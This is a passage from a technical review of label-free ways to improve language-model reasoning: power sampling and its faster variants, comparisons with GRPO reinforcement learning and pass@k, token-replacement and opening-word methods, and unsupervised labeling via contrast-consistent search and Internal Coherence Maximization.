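On MATH-500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, without using an answer key. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it recovers 87% of GRPO's gain over the starting model at temperature 1. But lowering the temperature brings most of the improvement and takes no extra computation. Measured from the low-temperature score, power sampling recovers 5.8 of 9.5 points, or 61%. The Qwen scores also call for caution because MATH-500 is contaminated.

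The Phi-3.5 results make power sampling look better than it is. Its lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on HumanEval is the largest in the table, but GRPO had lowered the model's score there from 21.3% to 13.4% and raised its MATH-500 score by only 0.6 points, so training had essentially failed. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling gained 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 14.7 on HumanEval. For the Qwen models, too, the HumanEval results compare power sampling with a model trained only on mathematics. They show that this training transferred poorly to code, but not how power sampling would compare with a model trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems.

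Power sampling had a clearer advantage in the variety of its answers. With several attempts per problem, it solved more of MATH-500 than the GRPO model. With many attempts, it matched the base model, while the GRPO model fell behind. This would help someone who can generate several programs and check them with a test suite.

The method needs no labels to run, but labels played some part in choosing its settings. Karan and Du chose a power of α = 4 because it worked best in their experiments, and they used a different proposal temperature for open-ended requests. The exact power seems to matter little on MATH-500, where accuracy was fairly stable for powers of 2 and above. The number of rewrites mattered somewhat more, with an increase from two to ten per block adding at most three or four points.

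### Faster samplers

Later samplers need less computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a model is nearly certain of most tokens, so rewriting them mostly reproduces the same text. Its sampler skips any block in which the model was never very uncertain. In the remaining blocks, it restarts just before an uncertain token and generates five alternatives at once. One version rewrites only the current block, while a slower one can also go back to earlier blocks.

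On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version limited to the current block ran 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as Karan and Du's algorithm on MATH-500 and 9.3 to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval, with both running in the same software. Its best MATH-500 score was 75.4%, and the slower version's was 75.8%. These scores use whichever of four uncertainty thresholds gave the highest benchmark accuracy, so a user without labels should expect slightly lower scores. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, accuracy was again higher than the original algorithm's on MATH-500 and about the same on the other two benchmarks.

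Power-SMC, another sampler from 2026, replaces the chain of rewrites with sequential Monte Carlo, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. It writes N candidates side by side. After each token, it multiplies a candidate's weight by

p(token | text so far)^α / q(token | text so far)

where q is the probability with which the sampler drew that token. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler discards candidates with low weights, copies those with high ones and resets all the weights to be equal. It decides when to do this from the effective sample size, 1 / (W₁² + … + W_N²), where the W's are the weights rescaled to add up to one. This is N when all candidates count equally and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight.

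In the published scores that Guo and colleagues collected, Power-SMC reached 74.2% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as the original algorithm. Best-of-N with 32 samples reached 68.4%, slightly less than low temperature alone. This suggests that power sampling does more than pick a probable response.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

That conclusion depends on how the best-of-N baseline works. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical samplers do not come close to the power distribution, and that a better version of best-of-N achieves much of the same improvement.

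In their Power-SMC run with 64 candidates and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the candidates descended from six distinct openings. The final responses had nearly the same log-probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although a correct sampler would move towards more probable responses as α rises. As α rose, the Metropolis-Hastings sampler behaved more like simple hill climbing, accepting rewrites that raised the probability and then getting stuck.

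If the samplers mainly search for probable text, a plain search should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested a search that generates 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. They also finetuned models to match the power distribution directly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model has a known optimum, proportional to p(y) × exp(reward / β). If the reward is β(α − 1) log p(y), the optimum is proportional to p(y) × p(y)^(α − 1), the power distribution. Their method, Power-RLOO, trains a low-rank adapter on this reward and needs no answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

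| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base: MATH-500 / GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct: MATH-500 / GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH-500 / GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Best-of-N, average per token | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Power-RLOO | Collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

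On MATH-500, best-of-N with copying achieved 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling, so this simple search accounts for most of the benefit there. On GPQA, it scored below low-temperature sampling for every model, but Power-SMC's largest gain there was less than a point, well within the margin of error for 198 questions.

Matching the power distribution more closely gave mixed results. Power-RLOO had the best scores on both benchmarks for the instruction-tuned Qwen model but trailed Power-SMC on MATH-500 for Phi-3.5. (Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-N beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their table shows the opposite for both models.) On the Qwen base model, training collapsed into very short responses. This happened because the power distribution itself can favor a short response over a longer one whose tokens are each more probable. A 10-token guess whose tokens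 each have a probability of 90% has a total probability of 35%, compared with 13% for a 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 98%. At α = 4, the guess becomes about 48 times as probable as the solution.

Karan and Du's results fit this account. Their sampler's responses on MATH-500 were slightly longer on average than the base model's (679 tokens against 600), which would be surprising if it were drawing from a distribution that strongly favours short responses. Incomplete sampling seems to avoid the worst effects of the target distribution, so a sampler that matched the target more accurately could produce worse answers. Users can check for this without labels by comparing the length of the selected responses with that of ordinary samples.

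### Training the sharpening into the weights

The samplers repeat their work for every question. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, instead train a model on a sampler's output so that it can give a similar answer in one attempt. The model being trained writes 16 candidates in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The scores determine which candidates the sampler copies or discards and how much weight each finished response gets in the training update. Training took 300 steps and used questions from GSM8K without their answers.

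On 250 problems from MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one response and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler. After Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained the model, it scored 78.4% with one response, achieving 94% of the sampler's gain. They also compared their method with GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, giving each method 300 steps and 9,600 generated answers. Their method scored 3.8 points higher on MATH-500 and 4.0 higher on GSM8K, but both differences were less than two standard errors. The GRPO run was small by usual standards, so the comparison applies to small training budgets. In 39% of the GRPO groups, all 16 answers received the same reward and therefore provided no training signal.

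Some of the gain is available without training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training raised the MATH-500 score at temperature 1 from 65.5% to 78.3%, but lowering the temperature of the untrained model gained 13.0 points. Training added more on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 8.4 points above the untrained model at the same low temperature. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained only about three points with an extra loss term that kept it close to the original model's low-temperature behaviour, and lost 4.75 points without it. The gain from lowering the temperature predicted how strong this term should be, but measuring that gain requires labels.

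Unlike Power-RLOO, this method did not collapse into short responses, probably because it follows the power distribution less closely. It is designed to remove the advantage a candidate would get from stopping early. In a test with a smaller model, the token probabilities after training corresponded to a power between 1.2 and 2.0, although the sampler's target was 4.

### Voting over sharpened samples

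It seems natural to combine the two approaches by sharpening the samples first and then taking a vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that this can turn a correct vote into a wrong one. Suppose that three ways of working out a problem lead to the correct answer, each with a probability of 0.15, and one leads to a particular wrong answer with 0.30. Many rare responses share the remaining 0.25. Among ordinary samples, the correct answer leads by 0.45 to 0.30. After raising each probability to the fourth power, the totals are

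correct: 3 × 0.15⁴ = 0.0015

wrong: 0.30⁴ = 0.0081

The wrong answer is now more than five times as probable as the correct one. In this example, any power above about 1.6 reverses the result. The correct answer gets the full benefit of its three solutions only if their probabilities are added before sharpening, but power sampling sharpens them first.

Yang and colleagues tested three models on programming, olympiad mathematics and university physics. They drew eight responses to each problem by ordinary sampling, then compared an unweighted vote with one that weighted each response by its probability raised to the power α − 1. With enough samples, the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted vote among responses drawn from the power distribution. Programs have no short final answer to count, so for those they picked a response by its similarity to the others.

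| Task and model | One response | Equal vote | Power-weighted vote, α = 4 | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: Nemotron 4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Programming: Qwen3.5 9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Programming: Ministral 8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Mathematics: Nemotron 4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5 9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
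| Mathematics: Ministral 8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| Physics: Nemotron 4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| Physics: Qwen3.5 9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Physics: Ministral 8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. In mathematics and physics, Nemotron did worse with eight power-weighted responses than with one response chosen at random.

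However, the experiment did not test fresh samples from a power sampler, and eight responses are very few for this kind of weighting. If two responses differ by 1 in log-probability, their weights at α = 4 differ by a factor of about 20. If they differ by 10, which is common for long responses, the factor is about ten trillion. One response will then often have nearly all the weight, and the vote becomes best-of-N by total log-probability, which favors short text. Yang and colleagues found that a weighted vote agreed with repeated runs of Power-SMC 99.55% of the time on 1,118 reading questions. But the weighted responses came from a Power-SMC run, so this result doesn't validate reweighting ordinary samples.

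The huge range of weights is also the second problem that Yang and colleagues identify. The same power barely changes the distribution on one question and reduces it to a single response on another. Their remedy, shown in the last column of the table, ranks the eight responses by probability and gives the highest-ranked ones at most about twice the weight of the lowest. It avoided the large losses and beat the equal vote in five cases, but never by more than 1.5 points. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also moves away from a single fixed power, and *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) and *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) redesign the sampler to keep more varied lines of reasoning. A new sampler for tasks with short answers should have to beat an equal vote that uses the same number of generated tokens. Karan and Du estimate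 that one power sample takes 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary response, which is enough for a vote over eight ordinary responses.

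## How much of reinforcement learning's gain can be had without training

Researchers agree that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes language models more accurate at mathematics and programming, but they disagree about why. It may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write. In the second case, better prompting or sampling might bring much of the same gain.

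*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes two effects of training. Training improves efficiency on a problem if the base and trained models can both solve it but the trained model does so more often. It expands capability if the trained model solves a problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Almost no problem meets the second definition literally, because a model gives nearly every text some tiny probability and would eventually produce a correct solution, as would choosing tokens at random. In practice, researchers choose a number of attempts k, often 256, and treat a problem as unsolvable for a model if all k attempts fail.

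### Base models catch up over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. They compared base Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, using the same zero-shot prompt for both. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The results followed the same pattern in programming and visual mathematics.

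The curves can cross because training may help on some problems and hurt on others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and training raises this to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%. But with 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 56% of the problems and the trained model 50%.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

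| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore seems to come from training for too long.

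The results on individual problems agree with the averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's mathematics scores over hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had reasoned correctly in at least one solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. Guessing does not explain the base model's success, though the AIME sample is tiny.

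Distillation finetunes a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gives a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

### Longer training and harder problems

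The main counterevidence comes from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL's trained model solved tasks that the base model failed even with many attempts. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this happened on some difficult coding tasks and some tasks unlike the training data, while performance on other tasks levelled off.

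ProRL's progress stopped after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that checkpoint, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. The model's mathematics scores began to rise again, whereas further training with 16 attempts made them worse. The researchers argue that an update can lower the probability of correct answers missing from the sample. A correct solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of samples of 16 but from only 0.6% of samples of 512. Some of the limits attributed to reinforcement learning may therefore come from its settings. However, the gain over a stalled checkpoint does not by itself show that the model can now solve problems the base model never could.

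GRPO also has trouble with problems the model never solves. It scores each answer only against others in the same group, so the model learns nothing when every answer in the group fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers includes a correct one less than 1% of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, examined which problems drive changes in pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Once a model gets even one of eight attempts at a problem right, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Extending their training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and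 lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During this training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. A fall in pass@256 therefore does not prove that the model learned nothing new. When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed, using a reward that also penalises wrong answers in such groups, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The gains from their finished method were more modest. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three problems out of 30, and roughly equalled the base model on the two larger benchmarks.

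Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Invisible Leash?* that the questions models could no longer solve after training outnumbered those they could newly solve. Several of them also worked on *BroRL*, so the conflicting results come partly from the same researchers.

A teacher can supply correct solutions that a model does not find on its own. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds, finetuning them on a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability and then running GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, the starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model separately. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved. The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while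 plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

The teacher's solutions bring in outside information, so this result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can discover alone. The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for its base version. Some of the 538 failures may have been problems of format or length.

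Studies of models' internals have not settled the dispute either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true, since training may change some of a model's internals and not others.

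### How the verdict depends on the number of attempts

Sun and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its trained version on MATH-500, using 24 different decoding settings. They counted the settings in which the base model did at least as well as the trained model with the same number of attempts:

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings where the base model matched or beat the trained one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

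The trained model looks better at four attempts, but the base model is slightly ahead in most settings at 16. MATH-500 is contaminated for this model family, which may help the base model catch up in fewer attempts.

Sun and colleagues then allowed the base model more attempts than the trained one, along with other search methods, and fitted a rule for how many it needs:

N(base) ≈ α × N(trained)^β

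They set β to 0.6 for MATH-500 and 1.0 for both GPQA and IFEval, a test of following instructions. If the trained model's attempts increase from one to 16, the base model needs about 5.3 times as many attempts as before to keep up on MATH-500, but 16 times as many on GPQA. The ratio of the base model's attempts to the trained model's therefore falls on MATH-500 but stays the same on GPQA. The rule predicted the trained model's scores with an average error of 3.4 points, but a baseline using only the base model's greedy decoding was about as accurate (3.7 points). On AIME, the rule's error rose to 12.5 points when the researchers extended the test to 256 attempts. The exponents are more useful as a description of these experiments than as a way to forecast what training will do.

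The number of attempts at which a base model catches up with its trained version varies between models as well as benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base solved 82.9% of MATH-500 with 16 attempts, slightly below the 84.4% its trained version solved with one. On AIME, the base model caught up only at 256 attempts.

All these comparisons use pass@k, which a user without an answer key can't count on achieving.

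### Which changes recover the gain

Zhang and colleagues looked for changes to a base model's output that would reproduce the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition problems, after removing those that also appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023. They tested different ways of generating answers on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem in most experiments. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

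| Method | Pass@1 | Share of training's gain | Runs the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 10.0 | 0% | No |
| Base model, power sampling | 10.9 | 10% | No |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 11.7 | 18% | No |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% | No |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7 | 51% | Yes |
| Trained model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% | Yes |
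| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% | Yes |

(The rows for power sampling and greedy decoding combine separate results for different years.)

Power sampling did no better than greedy decoding on these problems, and with Qwen3-8B-Base it did worse than both greedy and ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, it improved three models by 2.4 to 3.5 points over the baseline, or 18% to 27% of the gain from training. That baseline used a temperature of 0.6, so it already had some of the benefit of less random sampling.

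The sampler had particular trouble with long answers. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. One likely reason is that each repetition makes the next more predictable, so repetitive text has a high probability. Long answers may also have needed more than the sampler's ten rewriting attempts per block. The results are therefore evidence against this sampler within an 8,192-token limit, but they do not rule out a better one. A user can detect the problem without labels by counting unfinished and repetitive responses.

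Starting answers with "Alright" worked better. The trained model usually opens with this word, and when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to do the same and let it write the rest alone, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the untouched base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

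The most successful method, RL-Replace, combines the two models at every token:

1. Both models compute their probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far.
2. If they have the same most probable token, the program samples the next token from the base model as usual.
3. If their most probable tokens differ, the program uses the trained model's choice.

The base and trained models' choices differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average response of 6,217 tokens. Using the trained model's choices at those positions recovered 90.5% of its gain. Each replacement also changes the text the base model continues from, and the responses became almost as long as the trained model's.

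The program still depends on training, because it has to run the trained model at every step, first to find the disagreements and then to supply the tokens. Someone who has the trained model could use it alone and run one model instead of two. The 4% figure measures how rarely the models' top choices differ on these texts, not how hard it would be to find the right replacements without training, so it doesn't show that training was 96% unnecessary.

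The control experiments suggest that this would be hard. The base model's confidence is a good guide to where the two models' probabilities diverge most, so finding the uncertain positions is feasible, but choosing the token to use there is difficult. When the program kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's top token at each disagreement, it gained 1.5 points over the opening alone, compared with 5.2 points for the trained model's tokens.

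Imitating the trained model's habits by rule was worse. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting the word at points based on where the models tended to differ. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. Such hesitations help only when there is something to reconsider. In a sample of successful responses, "Alright", "Wait" and similar words made up less than 3% of the replacements, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

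### Why an opening word can matter so much

Wang and colleagues found that OLMo-3 7B matched its trained version on MATH-500 when its answers began with a two-token opening ending in "Okay". Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright," had a similar effect, raising its score from 72% to 87%.

They also showed how to find such an opening without labels or a trained model. A search first collects 20 two-token openings that the base model is already likely to use. The model then answers 30 unlabelled problems 16 times with each opening, and the program discards openings that leave too many responses without an answer. From the rest, it picks the one whose answers agree most, as measured by the lowest average entropy. The selection takes about 9,600 responses, and the user can then keep the same opening for every problem. For OLMo, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500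 that Wang and colleagues tested. A model can also agree on wrong answers, so a small labelled test is still sensible.

Reinforcement learning seems to find the same openings. It raised the probability of OLMo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same text, the trained and base models differed most in the first two positions and fairly little after that. When Wang and colleagues fixed the opening during training, further GRPO added little accuracy.

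The effect of an opening word comes from the training data. In OLMo's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a smaller version of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Length alone does not explain the benefit, because some other openings produced responses twice as long but scored below the model without any opening. An opening therefore leads a base model to produce a kind of text it learned in training, and can do little if the training data contained no such text.

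It is less clear why an opening recovered nearly all of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiments and only 35% in Zhang and colleagues'. Harder problems can explain at most part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues also saw large gains on AIME 2024. They allowed 31,744 tokens per response instead of 8,192. They also trained their own Qwen model on the easier MATH problems, which may have left a smaller gain to recover. Zhang and colleagues used "Alright", an opening taken from the trained model, without searching for the best one. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

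### Keeping more varied answers

RL-Replace also did better when Zhang and colleagues sampled many responses. For a separate run with Qwen3-4B, the table shows the percentage of the 120 AIME problems that each method solved at least once.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

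At 256 attempts, RL-Replace scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was similar, but the interval included zero. Using the trained model for 92% of responses and the base model for the rest scored 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within each response. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, RL-Replace 9.7 and the trained model 3.2.

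A model can keep most of the accuracy gained from training while losing less variety. This does not show that training created new solutions. The comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts, even though RL-Replace runs two models per attempt.

### Easy problems and hard problems

If a base model solves many of a task's problems on some attempts, an opening phrase and a lower temperature are worth trying before training. They add almost no compute per answer and can recover a large part of the gain from reinforcement learning. They help less with most released models, which already reason on their own.

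*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra samples add little when the model's first answer is already right, and can't help when the model is unable to produce a correct answer. They are useful when the first answer is wrong but another sample could be right.

Majority voting can solve some of these problems without labels, even on AIME. Zhang and colleagues' results by year imply that a vote over 16 base-model responses got 20 of the 120 problems right, or 16.7%. The vote achieved 72% of the gain that training brought to a single response, more than either power sampling or the "Alright" opening did. But it used about 52,000 tokens per problem, eight times as many as one response from the trained model. A vote over 16 of the trained model's responses scored 25.8%, so training still helped when voting was used.

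Voting can't select a correct answer that is less common than a wrong one. With a test suite or proof checker, a user could find the correct attempt and might not need to train the model. Without one, training is useful because it can make a rare solution common enough to appear on the first attempt or win a vote. If the model never produces a correct solution, ordinary GRPO has no correct attempts to reinforce either, and the user needs a stronger model, a teacher's solutions or some other source of information.

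## Having the model label its own data

A user who has no labels can have the model label a batch of inputs, then put the labelled inputs into a prompt as worked examples or finetune the model on them. This can help, even though the labels come from the model they are meant to improve, when the model encodes more information about a task than its answers to single questions show, because a program can compare labels for many inputs and discard inconsistent combinations.

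### Reading answers from activations

An early method of this kind ignores the model's written answers. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that if these numbers encode whether a statement is true, the encoding should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation never both come out true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a pattern in the activations that behaves this way:

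1. The program writes each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). It runs the model on both and records the activations at the last token.
2. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. This removes the most obvious difference between them, which is the last word.
3. It trains a linear probe, a very small classifier that turns a list of activations into a number p between 0 and 1.
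4. To answer a question, it averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and says yes if the result is above one half.

The training in step 3 uses no labels. It minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes that answer. It equals 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Neither term determines which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and made limited use of labels to pick the more accurate one.

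Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Zero-shot prompting scored 67.2% after a correction that forced an even split between the two answers, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%. CCS therefore achieved about a quarter of the supervised probe's gain over zero-shot prompting. Adding a misleading prefix of wrongly answered questions had little effect on most models, but it lowered the zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model did not lose accuracy, scoring 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it.

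### Features other than truth

Properties other than truth can also satisfy the two terms. If h is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, a probe that gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms exactly zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The proof does not show that a linear probe can represent the property or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

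In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%), while many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes predicted her opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

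Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, made the same mistakes. It also does nearly as well as CCS on ordinary benchmarks, so the logic built into CCS seems to contribute little. Both methods find whichever two-way distinction is most prominent in the activations, and on a clean benchmark that distinction often matches the correct answers.

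### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues added a second requirement in June 2025. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that are logically consistent and that also seem, to the model, to follow a single concept. It gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels:

P(D) = sum over items of log p(label of this item | this item, all other labelled items)

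To compute one term, the program puts all the other labelled items into the prompt as examples and records the probability the model gives to the remaining item's label. I(D) counts contradictions using simple rules that the user supplies, such as the rule that two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts, and Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

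Four claims adapted from their paper show how the score works:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Exactly one of the first two claims is true, and exactly one of the last two. The table uses invented probabilities and treats all four labels in each row as equally predictable for the model. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

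| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U at α = 1 | U at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

The second row gets every claim wrong, but it follows a clear rule, that "harmless" means "harmful", and contains no contradictions, so a check for logical consistency cannot rule it out. It scores lower than the first row only because the model has learned from its pretraining text what "harmless" usually means.

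The last row has the highest mutual predictability. After three examples marked "True", a fourth "True" is easy to predict whatever the claim is, so a search for predictable labels alone would tend to give every item the same label. At α = 1, the contradictions lower this row's score well below the first row's. At α = 50, the contradictions count for too little, and this row scores highest. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictory pairs directly. When they removed the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every item the same label on a task comparing two responses, but rarely did so on a set of factual questions.

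Trying every combination of labels is impossible, since even 100 items have 2¹⁰⁰ of them. ICM instead uses a form of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. The program gives eight randomly chosen items random labels and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, or returns to one it has already labelled. It favours unlabelled items that share a consistency rule with labelled ones.
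3. It shows the model all the other labelled items and gives the chosen item the label the model considers most probable.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, it compares the consistent ways to label the pair and selects the one with the highest U.
5. It keeps the new set if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the set with probability exp(Δ/T).

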